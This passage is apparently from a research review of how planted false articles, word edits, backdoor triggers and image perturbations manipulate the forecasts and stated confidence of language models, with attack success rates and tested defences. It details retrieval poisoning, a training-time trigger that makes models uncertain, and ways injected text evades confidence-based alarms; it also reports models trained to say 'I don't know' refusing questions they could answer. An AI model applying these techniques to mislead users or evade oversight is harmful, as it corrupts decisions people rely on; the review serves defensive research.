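Under forced placement, the article reversed 82% of opposing stock forecasts, averaged over Gemini, GPT-5.6 and GLM. Merely rerunning the system reversed 17%. With the article, the rate for individual models ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM to 97% for Grok. On market questions, the article reversed 74% of opposing forecasts, averaged over four models that all fell between 73% and 77%.

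Zhang and Stadie also put a genuine article, one the system had not retrieved, in the same position. This article was not meant to push the forecast in a particular direction, so they counted how often the decision changed at all. On stock questions, the decision could be up, down or no call (the predicted move was too small to act on). On market questions, it was whether the probability was above or below 50%.

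| Questions | Decisions changed by a genuine article | Decisions changed by the false article |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 22% | 64% |
| Prediction markets | 17% | 52% |

These figures are comparable with each other, but the 82% and 74% are higher partly because they count only forecasts that opposed the attacker.

Zhang and Stadie conclude that most of the effect comes from the invented claim rather than the mere presence of a new document. The control supports this, but it does not show that models respond more to false news than to equally important true news. A false article reports an event invented to settle the question, while a typical genuine article reports something less dramatic. If a regulator really had just fined a company billions of dollars, a good forecaster should also change its forecast.

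Genuine coverage can also push forecasts in the wrong direction. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, studied 65 prediction markets on whether one side would control a particular place in Ukraine by a given date. When English-language material pushed a forecast towards Russian capture, the push was wrong 64% to 72% of the time, judged against later market prices. But the average effect was small, with the models' overestimate of the chance of Russian capture rising from 2.0 percentage points to 3.4. One planted article moved Lu and Zhang's basic forecaster by 13 points, although the comparison is rough because the questions and models differ.

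The false article reversed 88% of opposing forecasts about politics and 83% about economic data, but only 51% about sports. It also had less influence on forecasts of more distant events. In a test with 37 stocks from ForecastBench, one article reversed 72% of opposing 7-day forecasts and 54% of 30-day forecasts. Lu and Zhang likewise had less success with questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which tend to be about more distant events. But those questions also have more detailed rules for deciding the outcome, which may have helped the models resist manipulation.

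None of these results measures calibration. The stock forecasts are expected returns, such as +1.4%, not probabilities. The market forecasts are probabilities, but Zhang and Stadie scored which side of 50% they fell on instead of using the Brier score. Their reversal rates show that stronger models follow a false article, but not how confident the models become in the wrong outcome.

### Why wider searches found the article

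The rates under forced placement apply only if the system reads the article, and simple systems usually failed to find it. Four of the five simple systems that Zhang and Stadie tested found it in 2% to 4% of runs on stock questions. The fifth, a hybrid that matched keywords as well as meaning, found it in 15%.

They then rebuilt the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system from published descriptions. (Stadie is also a lead author of the AIA Forecaster report.) Each cell below gives the share of runs that found the article under natural retrieval, then the share of opposing forecasts that reversed. The stock figures come from a subset of 60 questions.

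| Questions | Hybrid simple system | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% |
| Sports | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% |
| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% |
| Economic data | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% |

The rebuilt systems found the article in about 90% of runs because they search so much. Each of the AIA Forecaster's ten agents can search six times and reads five passages per search. Together they can read 300 passages, though with many repeats, from archives of about 3,000 to 4,500. The agents also word their searches differently, so an article that one search misses may turn up in another. For example, one agent might look for a company's earnings and another for its legal problems.

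A separate test supports this explanation. Zhang and Stadie gave the hybrid system several false articles about the same invented event. Using eight near-copies instead of one raised the system's chance of finding at least one false article from 21% to 28%. Using four articles that covered the event from different angles raised it from 25% to 59%. Lu and Zhang's articles also took different angles, which may be one reason extra articles helped their attacker so much.

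Once a stronger model was certain to read one false article, adding more did not reverse more forecasts. On 83 stock questions where the clean forecast clearly opposed the attacker, forced placement of either one or three false articles reversed 76% of forecasts. For these models, publishing more articles may help the attacker mainly by making the search more likely to find one.

The AIA Forecaster, which combines many forecasts, was harder to steer than simple systems with the same three models. Under forced placement on stock questions, the false article reversed 54% of the AIA Forecaster's opposing forecasts, compared with 80% for the simple systems. Most of this difference arose because each agent read about 22 passages, so the false article made up less of its evidence. Averaging the agents' forecasts added little protection. The protection also depended on the model. When Zhang and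 Stadie ran the AIA Forecaster with Grok 4.20, the reversal rate was 96%, about the same as for a single call to that model.

In the table's stock row, the hybrid system and the AIA Forecaster both reversed 33% of opposing forecasts, but the hybrid system's search rarely found the article. Many stock forecasts are close to zero, so a small change can reverse their sign, and 20% of the hybrid system's opposing forecasts changed sign even when its search missed the article. The politics results are clearer evidence of harm, with reversal rates of 63% and 74% for the two rebuilt systems.

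In one run, the Grok system first predicted that Disney's shares would rise 1.4% over five days, and seven of its eight internal forecasts were positive. Zhang and Stadie then added a false report of a $2.5 billion fine to the archive. The system found the report on its own and predicted a fall of 2.4%, with seven of the eight forecasts negative. Averaging the forecasts could not correct the error because the false report had shifted nearly all of them in the same direction.

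The 90% figure may not apply to the live systems. The rebuilt versions searched a small, fixed archive instead of the web, and the Grok version had no access to posts on X. On the web, an attacker's article would have to enter a search index and compete with far more pages. But a larger archive alone may not keep a search from finding the article, since Lu and Zhang's much simpler system found most of the false articles among 17.4 million genuine ones.

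### Two articles that contradict each other

An attacker might only want to make a forecast too uncertain to use. Zhang and Stadie tested this on 41 stock questions by placing two false articles with opposite implications in the same context. A cautious forecaster might respond by predicting a price change close to zero. Zhang and Stadie counted a forecast as "no call" if the predicted change was too small for a user to act on, for example less than 0.5% over one day or 1.5% over five days for a single stock.

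The models became more decisive when given the two contradictory articles. The share of forecasts that were no calls fell from 68% on clean runs to 31%, and the median predicted move was 1.9 times as large. One false article alone had already reduced the share of no calls to 30%, so the second article did not restore any caution.

Adding an opposing article took away the attacker's control over the direction of the forecasts. The share of forecasts that went in the direction the planted article supported was 86% when it appeared alone and 44% when an opposing article appeared beside it. Which article the model followed depended mostly on their content, though being placed first gave an article an advantage of about 9 percentage points.

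In some cases, the order of the planted reports changed the direction of the forecast. With no planted news, GLM-5.3 Flash predicted a rise of 0.6% for Texas Instruments. Zhang and Stadie then gave it two false reports, one of a large supply contract with Apple and one of a government antitrust lawsuit. It predicted a rise of 4.0% when the contract came first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit came first.

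The models mentioned the conflict in their written explanations in 83% of cases, but they did not hedge about the direction in any of the 614 explanations. The AIA Forecaster was also more decisive than on clean runs, and its share of no-calls fell from 76% to 61%. The fall was smaller than in the simple systems because some agents chose opposite sides and their forecasts partly cancelled out, which kept the average closer to zero.

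The question format may have contributed. The instructions always required a number, although the models could have given one near zero. A predicted return also doesn't show how uncertain the model is. A model could predict a 4% rise even if it gave a large fall almost the same probability. On a yes-or-no question, a model could express the conflict by moving its probability towards 50%, but Zhang and Stadie tested contradictory articles only on stocks.

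## Can confidence be moved without changing the answer?

An attacker can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Researchers have raised and lowered confidence by altering images, and have lowered it by rewording questions or tampering with a model's training. An attacker seeking targeted miscalibration would benefit most from raising confidence in an answer that is already wrong. Suppose a purchasing assistant prefers the wrong supplier with 60% confidence, and the company skips review only when confidence is above 95%. An attacker who raises the assistant's confidence to 96% gets the wrong supplier approved. Experiments with text have not yet isolated this effect, though one from November 2026 comes close.

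### Four attacks on image classifiers

The first attacks of this kind targeted image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier computes a probability for every class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv showed that small changes to pictures could lower confidence in right labels and raise it in wrong ones without changing any label. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, extended the idea to four goals:

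- **Underconfidence:** bring the top class's probability down until it barely exceeds the runner-up's.
- **Overconfidence:** push the top class's probability towards 100%.
- **Maximum miscalibration:** make the classifier underconfident where it is right and overconfident where it is wrong.
- **Random confidence:** give each picture a randomly chosen confidence, which looks less extreme but means nothing.

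The attacks targeted two standard kinds of classifier on image collections that included everyday objects and German traffic signs. The attacker had full access to the classifier in one version, and in the other could only submit pictures and read the resulting probabilities. Both versions rejected any change to a picture that altered its label.

A maximum miscalibration attack can raise ECE to at most 1 − q/K, where q is the classifier's accuracy and K is the number of classes. For a classifier with four classes and 80% accuracy, the attacker raises confidence to 100% on the 20% of predictions that are wrong, making the gap between confidence and accuracy 1. On the correct predictions, the attacker can lower confidence only to 25%, because the largest of four probabilities cannot be smaller than that. The gap there is 0.75, so ECE is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.80.

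Accuracy is still 80% because every label is unchanged. An operator who monitors only accuracy will miss the attack, even though the classifier is now most confident where it is wrong. But the attacker needs to know which labels are right, and in practice may have to guess.

### Lowering the confidence a language model states

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) studies the confidence percentages that language models state, rather than pictures. Obadinma and Zhu mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from each of three collections: medical entrance exams, common misconceptions, and true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning.

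The researchers asked the model for its confidence in four ways. They had it answer directly with a percentage, reason first, give a percentage for each step of its reasoning, or answer three times so that they could average the percentages. All the attacks aimed to lower confidence. Some reworded the question while keeping its meaning similar. Others added a fixed string of words to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model.

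The table shows averages over the three collections and four methods. For the added words, it also shows a placebo string of random words about confidence.

| Change | Model | Fall in mean confidence (points) | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the question | Both | 5.8 | 22% | 35% |
| Words replaced, swapped or removed | Both | 7.6 | 42% | 74% |
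| Random words in the system prompt | Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 45% | 62% |
| Optimised words in the system prompt | Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 56% | 62% |
| Random words in the system prompt | GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 6% | 21% |
| Optimised words in the system prompt | GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 7% | 26% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall in confidence of up to 30 points, comes from one combination of model, method and collection. Typical falls were much smaller. Replacing, swapping or removing words lowered confidence on 42% of questions, and the fall on those questions was about 18 points.

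In the placebo test on Llama-3-8B, adding random words changed almost as many answers as adding the optimised ones, but it hardly affected average confidence. Most of the answer changes therefore came from adding any text at all, while the fall in confidence depended on the choice of words. The attacks that changed the question's wording have no comparable placebo. They also made repeated edits and stopped as soon as the answer changed, so their figures overstate how often a single edit would change an answer.

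Obadinma and Zhu tested whether confidence could fall on its own by repeating the attack that replaces, swaps or removes words, but rejecting every edit that changed the answer. Mean confidence still fell by 9.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 5.0 for GPT-3.5, compared with 10.2 and 5.1 under the unrestricted attack. Word edits can therefore lower stated confidence almost as much when the answer has to stay the same.

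Stated confidence otherwise changed little when questions were damaged, and lowering it substantially required searching for the right words. When the researchers deleted a question's most important words one by one, more and more answers changed, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even after most of the question was gone.

Lowering a model's confidence in right answers can do harm even when the answers don't change. Obadinma and Zhu describe a lawyer whose software flags past cases when a model is highly confident that they are relevant. An attacker who tampers with the case database could lower that confidence, so the lawyer would never look at some relevant cases.

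### ECE and token probabilities under attack

ECE was an unreliable sign of these attacks. Obadinma and Zhu measured it on two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, whose mean confidence fell by 4 to 7 points. For GPT-4o, ECE rose in 16 of 24 comparisons. The largest rise was from 0.097 to 0.229, on medical questions when the model reasoned first. For Llama-3-70B, ECE rose in only 10 of 24. Both models were often overconfident before the attacks, so a successful attack could lower ECE by bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy.

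The researchers also compared stated confidence with token probabilities on Llama-3-8B. The two were poorly correlated even before the attacks, and the correlation fell in only 7 of 12 comparisons, which is weak support for their conclusion that the attacks widened the mismatch. The effect was clearer when they added typing errors to the true-or-false questions. Average stated confidence fell from 43% to 20%, while confidence based on token probabilities rose from 92% to 96%, so someone monitoring only token probabilities would have missed the drop.

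### Better calibration did not protect the models

The method that asks for a percentage at each step produced less overconfident answers, but it was also the easiest to attack. With GPT-3.5, replacing, swapping or removing words lowered confidence by about 13 points under this method and by about 1 point when the model answered directly. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that better-calibrated methods are no less vulnerable.

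Their calibration figures complicate this conclusion. On the two larger models, the step-by-step method had a lower ECE than direct answers on two of the three collections, but a higher one on the medical questions. Its vulnerability may have more to do with combining several percentages into one, since a change in any of them moves the result, whereas a direct answer tends to stay at a habitual figure such as 95%. The experiment does show that choosing the method with the lowest ECE on clean questions does not protect against the attack.

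All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 are weak by current standards. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested non-adversarial changes in prompt wording and found that stated confidence was fairly stable, but less so in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The results for Llama-3-8B may therefore exaggerate the problem for larger models. But stability under ordinary rewording does not rule out a successful attack, since Obadinma and Zhu had to search for wording that worked.

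### A trigger added in training

An attacker who can alter a model's training has much more control. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The triggers they tested were a short string of text, a small change in the prompt's wording, and a rewrite of the prompt in the style of Shakespeare.

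They fine-tuned four open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a trigger. On questions with the trigger, the training pushed the probabilities of the answer options towards equality. On all questions, it rewarded the model for keeping its original answer. With six options, a successful attack could lower the original answer's probability from, say, 90% to slightly above 17%. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

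With the text trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth, Yi-34B. This measure is lenient, because any increase in uncertainty counts as success. Success rates stayed high for three models when the researchers asked them to reason first or tested them on medical questions not used in training. For Mistral-7B, the rate fell to 77% with reasoning and 57% on medical questions.

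Zeng and colleagues only made models less certain. Their method pushes probabilities towards a pattern the attacker chooses, so a different pattern could in principle make a model more certain of its wrong answers, but they did not test this.

Changing a model's internal activity while it runs can also raise or lower its stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes doing this by adding a signal to that activity just after the model's answer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence rose or fell roughly in proportion to the strength of such a signal. The model was only stating its confidence when the signal was added, not solving the problem, so the change did not depend on a new answer.

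Someone who can only post a web comment or add a document to a collection has neither kind of access. They cannot train the model to respond to a trigger in a new way, so they have to find text that already produces the response they want. But planting text is far easier than getting a company to adopt a tampered model.

### Raising confidence in wrong answers with images

The clearest evidence that an attacker can raise a model's confidence in answers that are already wrong comes from models that answer questions about pictures. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four open models on three sets of questions. They made small changes to each picture and required the model's written answer to stay exactly the same. The changes lowered confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones.

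The seven measures of confidence included token probabilities and small programs that estimate confidence from the model's internal activity. On the original pictures, the median AUROC across these measures was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. Under attack, it was 0.09 or lower in all twelve combinations, so wrong answers almost always had higher confidence than right ones.

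That attacker knew which answers were right. A second attacker, without that knowledge, lowered confidence where it was high and raised it where it was low. The researchers tested this on two measures, and AUROC still fell below 0.5 in every combination. An attacker can therefore do damage with a rough guess about which answers are wrong.

The researchers also simulated a system that accepts an answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that 10% of wrong answers on the original pictures passed. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one test where half of all answers were wrong, the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 74% to 18%.

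This attack requires access to the model's internal calculations, and images altered for one model had little effect on another. When a separate model judged whether the answers were right, its average AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57 if the attacker had no access to that model, and to 0.29 if the attacker had full access. The results show that confidence can rise while a wrong answer stays the same, but not that an attacker can do this with ordinary text.

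### Raising confidence with text alone

Obadinma and Zhu did not run attacks designed to raise confidence, because they expected little effect on models whose confidence was already high. They did add direct instructions about confidence to the questions. Where these lowered average confidence, the mean drop was 21 points for Llama-3-8B and 27 for GPT-3.5. Where they raised it, the mean rise was less than 7 points for each model. The largest rise was 28 points, for GPT-3.5 with the step-by-step method, where average confidence had started at only 69%. So added text can raise confidence when it is not already near the maximum.

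But these instructions also changed many answers, and the published averages combine right and wrong answers. The instructions were part of the user's question, which is a more privileged position than a web page. These results therefore do not show that planted text can raise confidence in a particular wrong answer.

*URAG* (2026) showed models the confidence scores from their first attempt instead of giving them instructions. This changed their uncertainty, but only slightly in most of the RAG systems tested. The scores were genuine, so this was not an attack.

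Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*. They studied programs that use a language model to sort text into categories, such as news by topic. A note planted in the text led the model to choose the attacker's category. The safeguard was an alarm that went off when the model's confidence was low.

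On news articles, low confidence distinguished hijacked answers from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. But an alarm based on low confidence, with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, missed 36% to 73% of hijacked answers across three language models. When the planted note also claimed that the attacker's category was certain, the alarm missed 95% to 100% of them.

The difference between the two notes is good evidence that a claim of certainty can raise confidence in a wrong answer. It does not show that the claim can raise confidence in a mistake the model would have made anyway, because the attacker's note caused the wrong answer. The two notes may also have succeeded on different texts, in which case some of the difference would come from the texts.

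A direct test would start with questions that a model gets wrong in a clean run. Researchers would add text that supports the model's wrong answer, keep the cases where the answer stays the same, and compare the change in confidence with the change caused by a harmless document. Li and colleagues' four-way sorting cannot provide this test because it starts from answers that were right on clean pages.

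An attacker might be able to raise the token probabilities of an answer without changing the answer, because Kim and Kang found that these probabilities can rise sharply when only the text before the answer changes. But they did not test text planted by an attacker. Stated confidence might rise less, since it is often already close to 100%.

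## Why does confidence follow the text a model reads?

A language model's confidence follows the text it reads because the model computes both its answer and its confidence from that text, and nothing in the computation checks whether the text is true.

### From a passage to a probability

A model gives each possible next token a probability that depends on its whole context, which includes the question, the retrieved passages and whatever it has written so far. When a passage states or clearly implies an answer, the model gives that answer's tokens more probability and the alternatives less. Several passages that agree can strengthen this effect.

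Agreement among samples then follows from the probability of each answer. Suppose a purchasing assistant with no information is equally likely to name either of two suppliers. Ten answers will all match only about 0.2% of the time. If a passage raises the probability of one supplier to 95%, all ten will match about 60% of the time. Stated confidence depends less directly on these probabilities, but the model writes its percentage after reading the same passage and giving its own answer, so the passage can influence that too.

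Genuine documents often raise confidence in this way. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) examined questions that three models answered correctly both with and without relevant documents, so any change was in confidence alone. The documents significantly raised the models' token probabilities in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

Misleading documents can also make a model confident in a wrong answer. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) studied questions that models first answered correctly from memory and then got wrong after reading misleading text. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, was more certain of its new wrong answers than it had been of the right ones.

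### Less variation under attack

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured token probability and agreement in the same attack in *When Context Bites*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model read five retrieved passages on clean runs, and planted passages replaced two of them on attacked runs. It answered every question ten times.

With the planted passages, the average token probability was higher and varied less, and the ten answers were more alike. The three remaining genuine passages did not make the model less certain overall.

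Ren and colleagues show these results in charts without exact figures, and the results come from one small model. The comparison also favours the planted passages, because they supplied an answer and some of the ordinary Wikipedia passages may not have. Truthful passages that stated the answer just as plainly might have raised confidence as much. That would fit the mechanism, but high confidence would then not be enough to identify an attack.

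Ren and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the context affects the next token. The model spread its attention fairly evenly over the passages on clean runs but concentrated it on the planted ones on attacked runs. A simple classifier could use these patterns to tell attacked runs from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93 on three question sets. They conclude that attacks succeed by capturing the model's attention. But the classifier also worked well when the attack failed, so concentrated attention alone does not produce a wrong answer.

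Uncertainty measures based on agreement treat variation among a model's answers as a warning sign, so they fail when planted text removes the variation. They miss many errors even without an attacker. In tests reported in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), a system answered each question five times. With dense retrieval, which searches by meaning, all five answers agreed in 59% of the cases where the system was wrong. With retrieval from a graph of facts, the figure was 42%, ranging from 8% on clinical questions to 55% on a set of multi-step questions. No formula for combining the five answers can flag these errors, because the answers are the same.

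### Helpful and unhelpful documents

The effect of ordinary documents depends mainly on whether one of them contains the answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models of about 7 billion parameters different mixes of helpful and unhelpful documents. The unhelpful ones resembled the question in wording or topic but did not support the correct answer. The table shows Brier scores, with confidence measured as the share of 16 samples that agree. It excludes questions the model refused to answer.

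| Documents | English questions (Llama) | Chinese questions (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 5 helpful, 5 unhelpful | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| 1 helpful, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.075 |

One helpful document greatly improved the models' Brier score, and ten extra unhelpful ones hardly changed it. Part of the improvement came from the models getting more answers right, which also lowers the score.

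When all ten documents were unhelpful, the models became overconfident in the answers they gave, but they also refused more questions. Qwen2.5-7B refused 36% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with none of them without documents. Only 17% of the answers it gave were right, down from 41% without documents.

These results suggest that models are good at finding the one passage that contains an answer. Planted text can exploit this skill because it also supplies an answer, and passages that merely share its topic don't contradict it.

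A model can still be poorly calibrated when a correct passage accompanies the false ones. When Liu and colleagues added two false passages to a correct one, ECE rose sharply in the two models they examined most closely, but average stated confidence stayed about the same. Adding passages unrelated to the question raised stated confidence. *URAG* found that ten irrelevant documents made most RAG systems less accurate and less certain on two of three tasks, so extra text does not always increase confidence. Liu and colleagues always included a correct passage, which may explain some of the difference.

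### Doubts that do not reach the forecast

A careful reader would discount a surprising claim from an unknown website. To test whether their basic forecaster would too, Lu and Zhang attributed the same false articles to different publishers. The publisher made little difference. The articles raised the forecaster's probability by 21.5 points when attributed to major wire services, 21.4 points when attributed to the outlets most common in the archive, and 21.2 points when attributed to obscure sites. The model was small, and because it forecast from summaries, the publishers' names may have been lost before the final step.

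Larger models also have trouble acting on the quality of a source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, told models to ignore untrustworthy sources and answer "I don't know" if they had no reliable information. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy information almost every time. The models did much better on a second task that also depended on source quality, which suggests they can recognise a poor source but still copy from it.

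Zhang and Stadie found a similar gap with newer models and false news. They showed four models 975 passages one at a time and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. The false-alarm rate ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5.

A flag is weak evidence because there are so many false alarms. In this test, one passage in five was fabricated, and only about 35% of the flagged passages were fabricated. If one passage in a hundred were fabricated, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that only about 2% of flagged passages were fabricated. Zhang and Stadie explain that a model cannot verify events after its training data ends, so surprising true news looks much like invented news.

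The models could still compare passages. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they identified it 94% of the time. But in ordinary use, a forecaster's prompt does not state how many of its passages are false.

When forecasting, the models seldom questioned, unprompted, whether the invented event had happened. In the simple system, 95% of the written explanations gave the event as the reason for the forecast, and only 6% questioned whether it was real. Another language model classified these explanations, and one of the researchers spot-checked the classifications. The models' instructions were to weigh evidence, which may be why they rarely tried to verify it.

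The AIA Forecaster's supervising model recorded more doubts about the evidence, but these did not make the system's forecast more cautious. In 29% of attacked runs, its output mentioned that the event came from a single report or was missing from other coverage. The supervisor's forecast replaced the agents' average only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. In a separate test where the system did its own searches, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the false article.

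Asking a model to judge its sources first may not help much either. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a small test in which a model rated the trustworthiness of its documents before revising its answers to questions about common misconceptions. The model's score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. The test had no planted false documents, so there may have been little to correct.

### Training on noisy documents

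Liu and colleagues' method, NOVA, trains a model to assess its passages before it states a confidence. The model learns three rules:

- If passages contradict each other, answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without any passages.
- Ignore irrelevant passages.
- If no passage helps, answer from memory.

The researchers trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each on about 2,000 of its own responses. They selected responses in which the model had judged the passages correctly, followed the rules and stated a confidence close to the outcome.

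The table shows averages over the four models and four question sets, using passages that included deliberate noise.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.66 |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.406 | 0.65 |
| NOVA | 0.296 | 0.73 |

Putting the rules in the prompt reduced ECE about half as much as NOVA did, but it made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training on answers and confidence figures without the written assessment of the passages did not reduce average ECE. The assessment therefore seems to matter more than practice at producing suitable confidence figures. NOVA also reduced average ECE from 0.49 to 0.30 on passages from an ordinary retriever.

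An ECE of 0.30 is still poor, and Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the rules. Every training example with a false passage also included the correct one, so the model learned to respond to contradictions. A planted claim about a recent event may go uncontradicted, and the model's memory may contain nothing about the event. An attacker might even use the first rule to make the model disregard a true document, just by planting a contradiction.

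*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained models with a reward that penalises confident errors. This reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) by 31% across two models and three question sets. Both training and testing used ordinary Wikipedia passages, so the improvement may not carry over to planted text.

Training a model to admit ignorance can make it refuse more questions it could answer. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reply "I don't know" to questions it could not answer correctly. When given ten unhelpful documents, the trained model refused 68% of the questions it could answer from memory, up from 36% before training. Its Brier score, now including refusals, worsened from 0.325 to 0.408. A version trained to give the right answer from a mix of helpful and unhelpful documents scored 0.189 and refused no questions.

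### A better-calibrated forecaster that moved further

Better calibration on clean runs did not protect Lu and Zhang's forecaster from false articles. Their "calibrated" version had a lower ECE than the basic one before the attack (0.242 against 0.343), but five false articles supporting "yes" raised its probability by 22 points, against 18 for the basic version, after subtracting the placebo's effect. The two versions had almost the same reversal rates.

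Lu and Zhang attribute the larger shift to stricter filtering, which removed a larger share of the genuine news than of the false articles. False ones made up 3.7 of the 5 articles the calibrated version kept, compared with 4.1 of 10 in the basic version.

This explanation is plausible, but other differences between the versions could also account for the result. The calibrated version had different instructions, including one to discount speculative coverage, and its clean forecasts were lower on average, so they had more room to rise. Still, the result shows that these changes can improve calibration on ordinary news without making a forecaster harder to manipulate.

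### Telling the model to be careful

Li and colleagues repeated their web-page attacks with an instruction telling the models to ignore all external information, and again with one telling them to consider it cautiously and weigh it against the page's original figures. Each cell shows ECE in percent with neither instruction, with the first, and with the second.

| Model | False conclusion | False interpretation |
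|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 47.2 / 3.7 / 21.7 | 41.1 / 2.2 / 45.3 |
| Jev 1.14 | 6.9 / 1.3 / 1.7 | 52.8 / 3.4 / 57.4 |
| Luna Decisions | 45.7 / 34.8 / 33.6 | 11.8 / 10.6 / 9.8 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 46.9 / 17.6 / 22.2 | 38.6 / 8.2 / 44.1 |

The cautious instruction reduced ECE under false conclusions for all four models but increased it under false interpretations for three of them. The attacks' success rates followed the same pattern. For Jev 1.13, the instruction lowered the success rate of false conclusions from 62% to 44% but raised that of false interpretations from 61% to 67%.

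Comparing a false conclusion with the figures can expose the error. But Li and colleagues suggest that a model told to weigh a false interpretation is more likely to use it in its calculations.

Telling the models to ignore external information worked much better for three of the four and barely changed their accuracy on clean pages. But the original figures on these pages were always enough to find the answer, whereas a RAG system or a news-based forecaster needs outside information.

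### About thirty tokens of reasoning

Li and colleagues also tested whether a little written reasoning would help. They compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a chat model built on the same base model, on 48 of the tasks. Each task had two attacked pages, one for each kind of false claim, for a total of 96. The table shows results with the cautious instruction.

| Model | Right answers on attacked pages | Average time |
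|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 38.5% | 0.29 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68.8% | 1.19 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning effort | 95.8% | 1.94 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, high reasoning effort | 99.0% | 1.87 s |

At low effort, the chat model wrote an average of 28 tokens of reasoning, about one sentence. Accuracy rose 57 points, from 38.5% to 95.8%. Switching to the chat model without reasoning accounts for 30 of those points, and reasoning accounts for the other 27. The instruction mattered too, since accuracy at low effort was 83.3% without it.

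Written reasoning fits the mechanism because it changes the context. Once the model has written out the calculation, that working also influences the answer and can counteract the planted comment. This should help most when the model can derive the truth from the page, as it could on all of these pages.

The test is small and artificial, and the low-effort result is based on 92 right answers out of 96. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on harder material, and related evidence is mixed. Models with long reasoning did better on the SMeL Test, but they sometimes repeated bad information from their own reasoning while warning against it. *AdversarialCoT* (2026) reports that a single planted document aimed at a model's reasoning can substantially reduce the model's accuracy. In Shah and Ozgur's search experiment, one false article also misled GPT-5, a reasoning model, which could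 not calculate the answer and had to decide which articles to trust.

The 48-task comparison also measured only accuracy. The chat model returned an action without a probability, so the test cannot show whether the model would have had low confidence in its few remaining errors. It might not have, since a model that reasons its way to a wrong answer tends to give that answer a high token probability.

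## Does the damage stay confined to the targeted questions?

The damage should stay mostly confined to the targeted questions when a system answers each question separately, because it will never retrieve the planted text for most other questions. This protection weakens when questions share documents, summaries, a conversation or a memory. It may fail completely if a developer later trains the model on the planted text.

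A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so its answer and its confidence depend only on the context and on chance in the choice of tokens. If an attack leaves a question's context unchanged, the model is exactly as likely as before to give each answer at each level of confidence. The attacker therefore doesn't have to write text that works selectively, because the retriever returns it for only some questions.

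For the untargeted questions, U, the effect is a simple product:

change in gap(U) = share of U that retrieves planted text × average change in the gap on those questions

Suppose the planted text raises the gap by 0.5 wherever the model reads it. If retrieval returns it for 90% of the targeted questions and 2% of the untargeted ones, gap(T) rises by 0.45 and gap(U) by only 0.01.

The argument has a small exception. Many keyword retrievers give more weight to words that are rare in the collection. A large batch of planted documents could change which words are rare, and so reorder the genuine documents even for a question that retrieves no planted ones.

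### Forecasts that missed the planted article

The attacks on forecasters can be used to test this argument because the search sometimes missed the planted articles. When it returned none of them, the average shift in Lu and Zhang's basic forecaster was about zero, compared with 26 points when a planted article ranked first. Individual forecasts still moved, but they also differed by an average of 6 points between two clean runs.

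Zhang and Stadie report how often forecasts that opposed the attacker reversed with and without the article in the context.

| Questions | Article in context | Article not in context | Two clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 76% | 20% | 17% |
| Prediction markets | 74% (forced placement) | 4.8% | Not reported |

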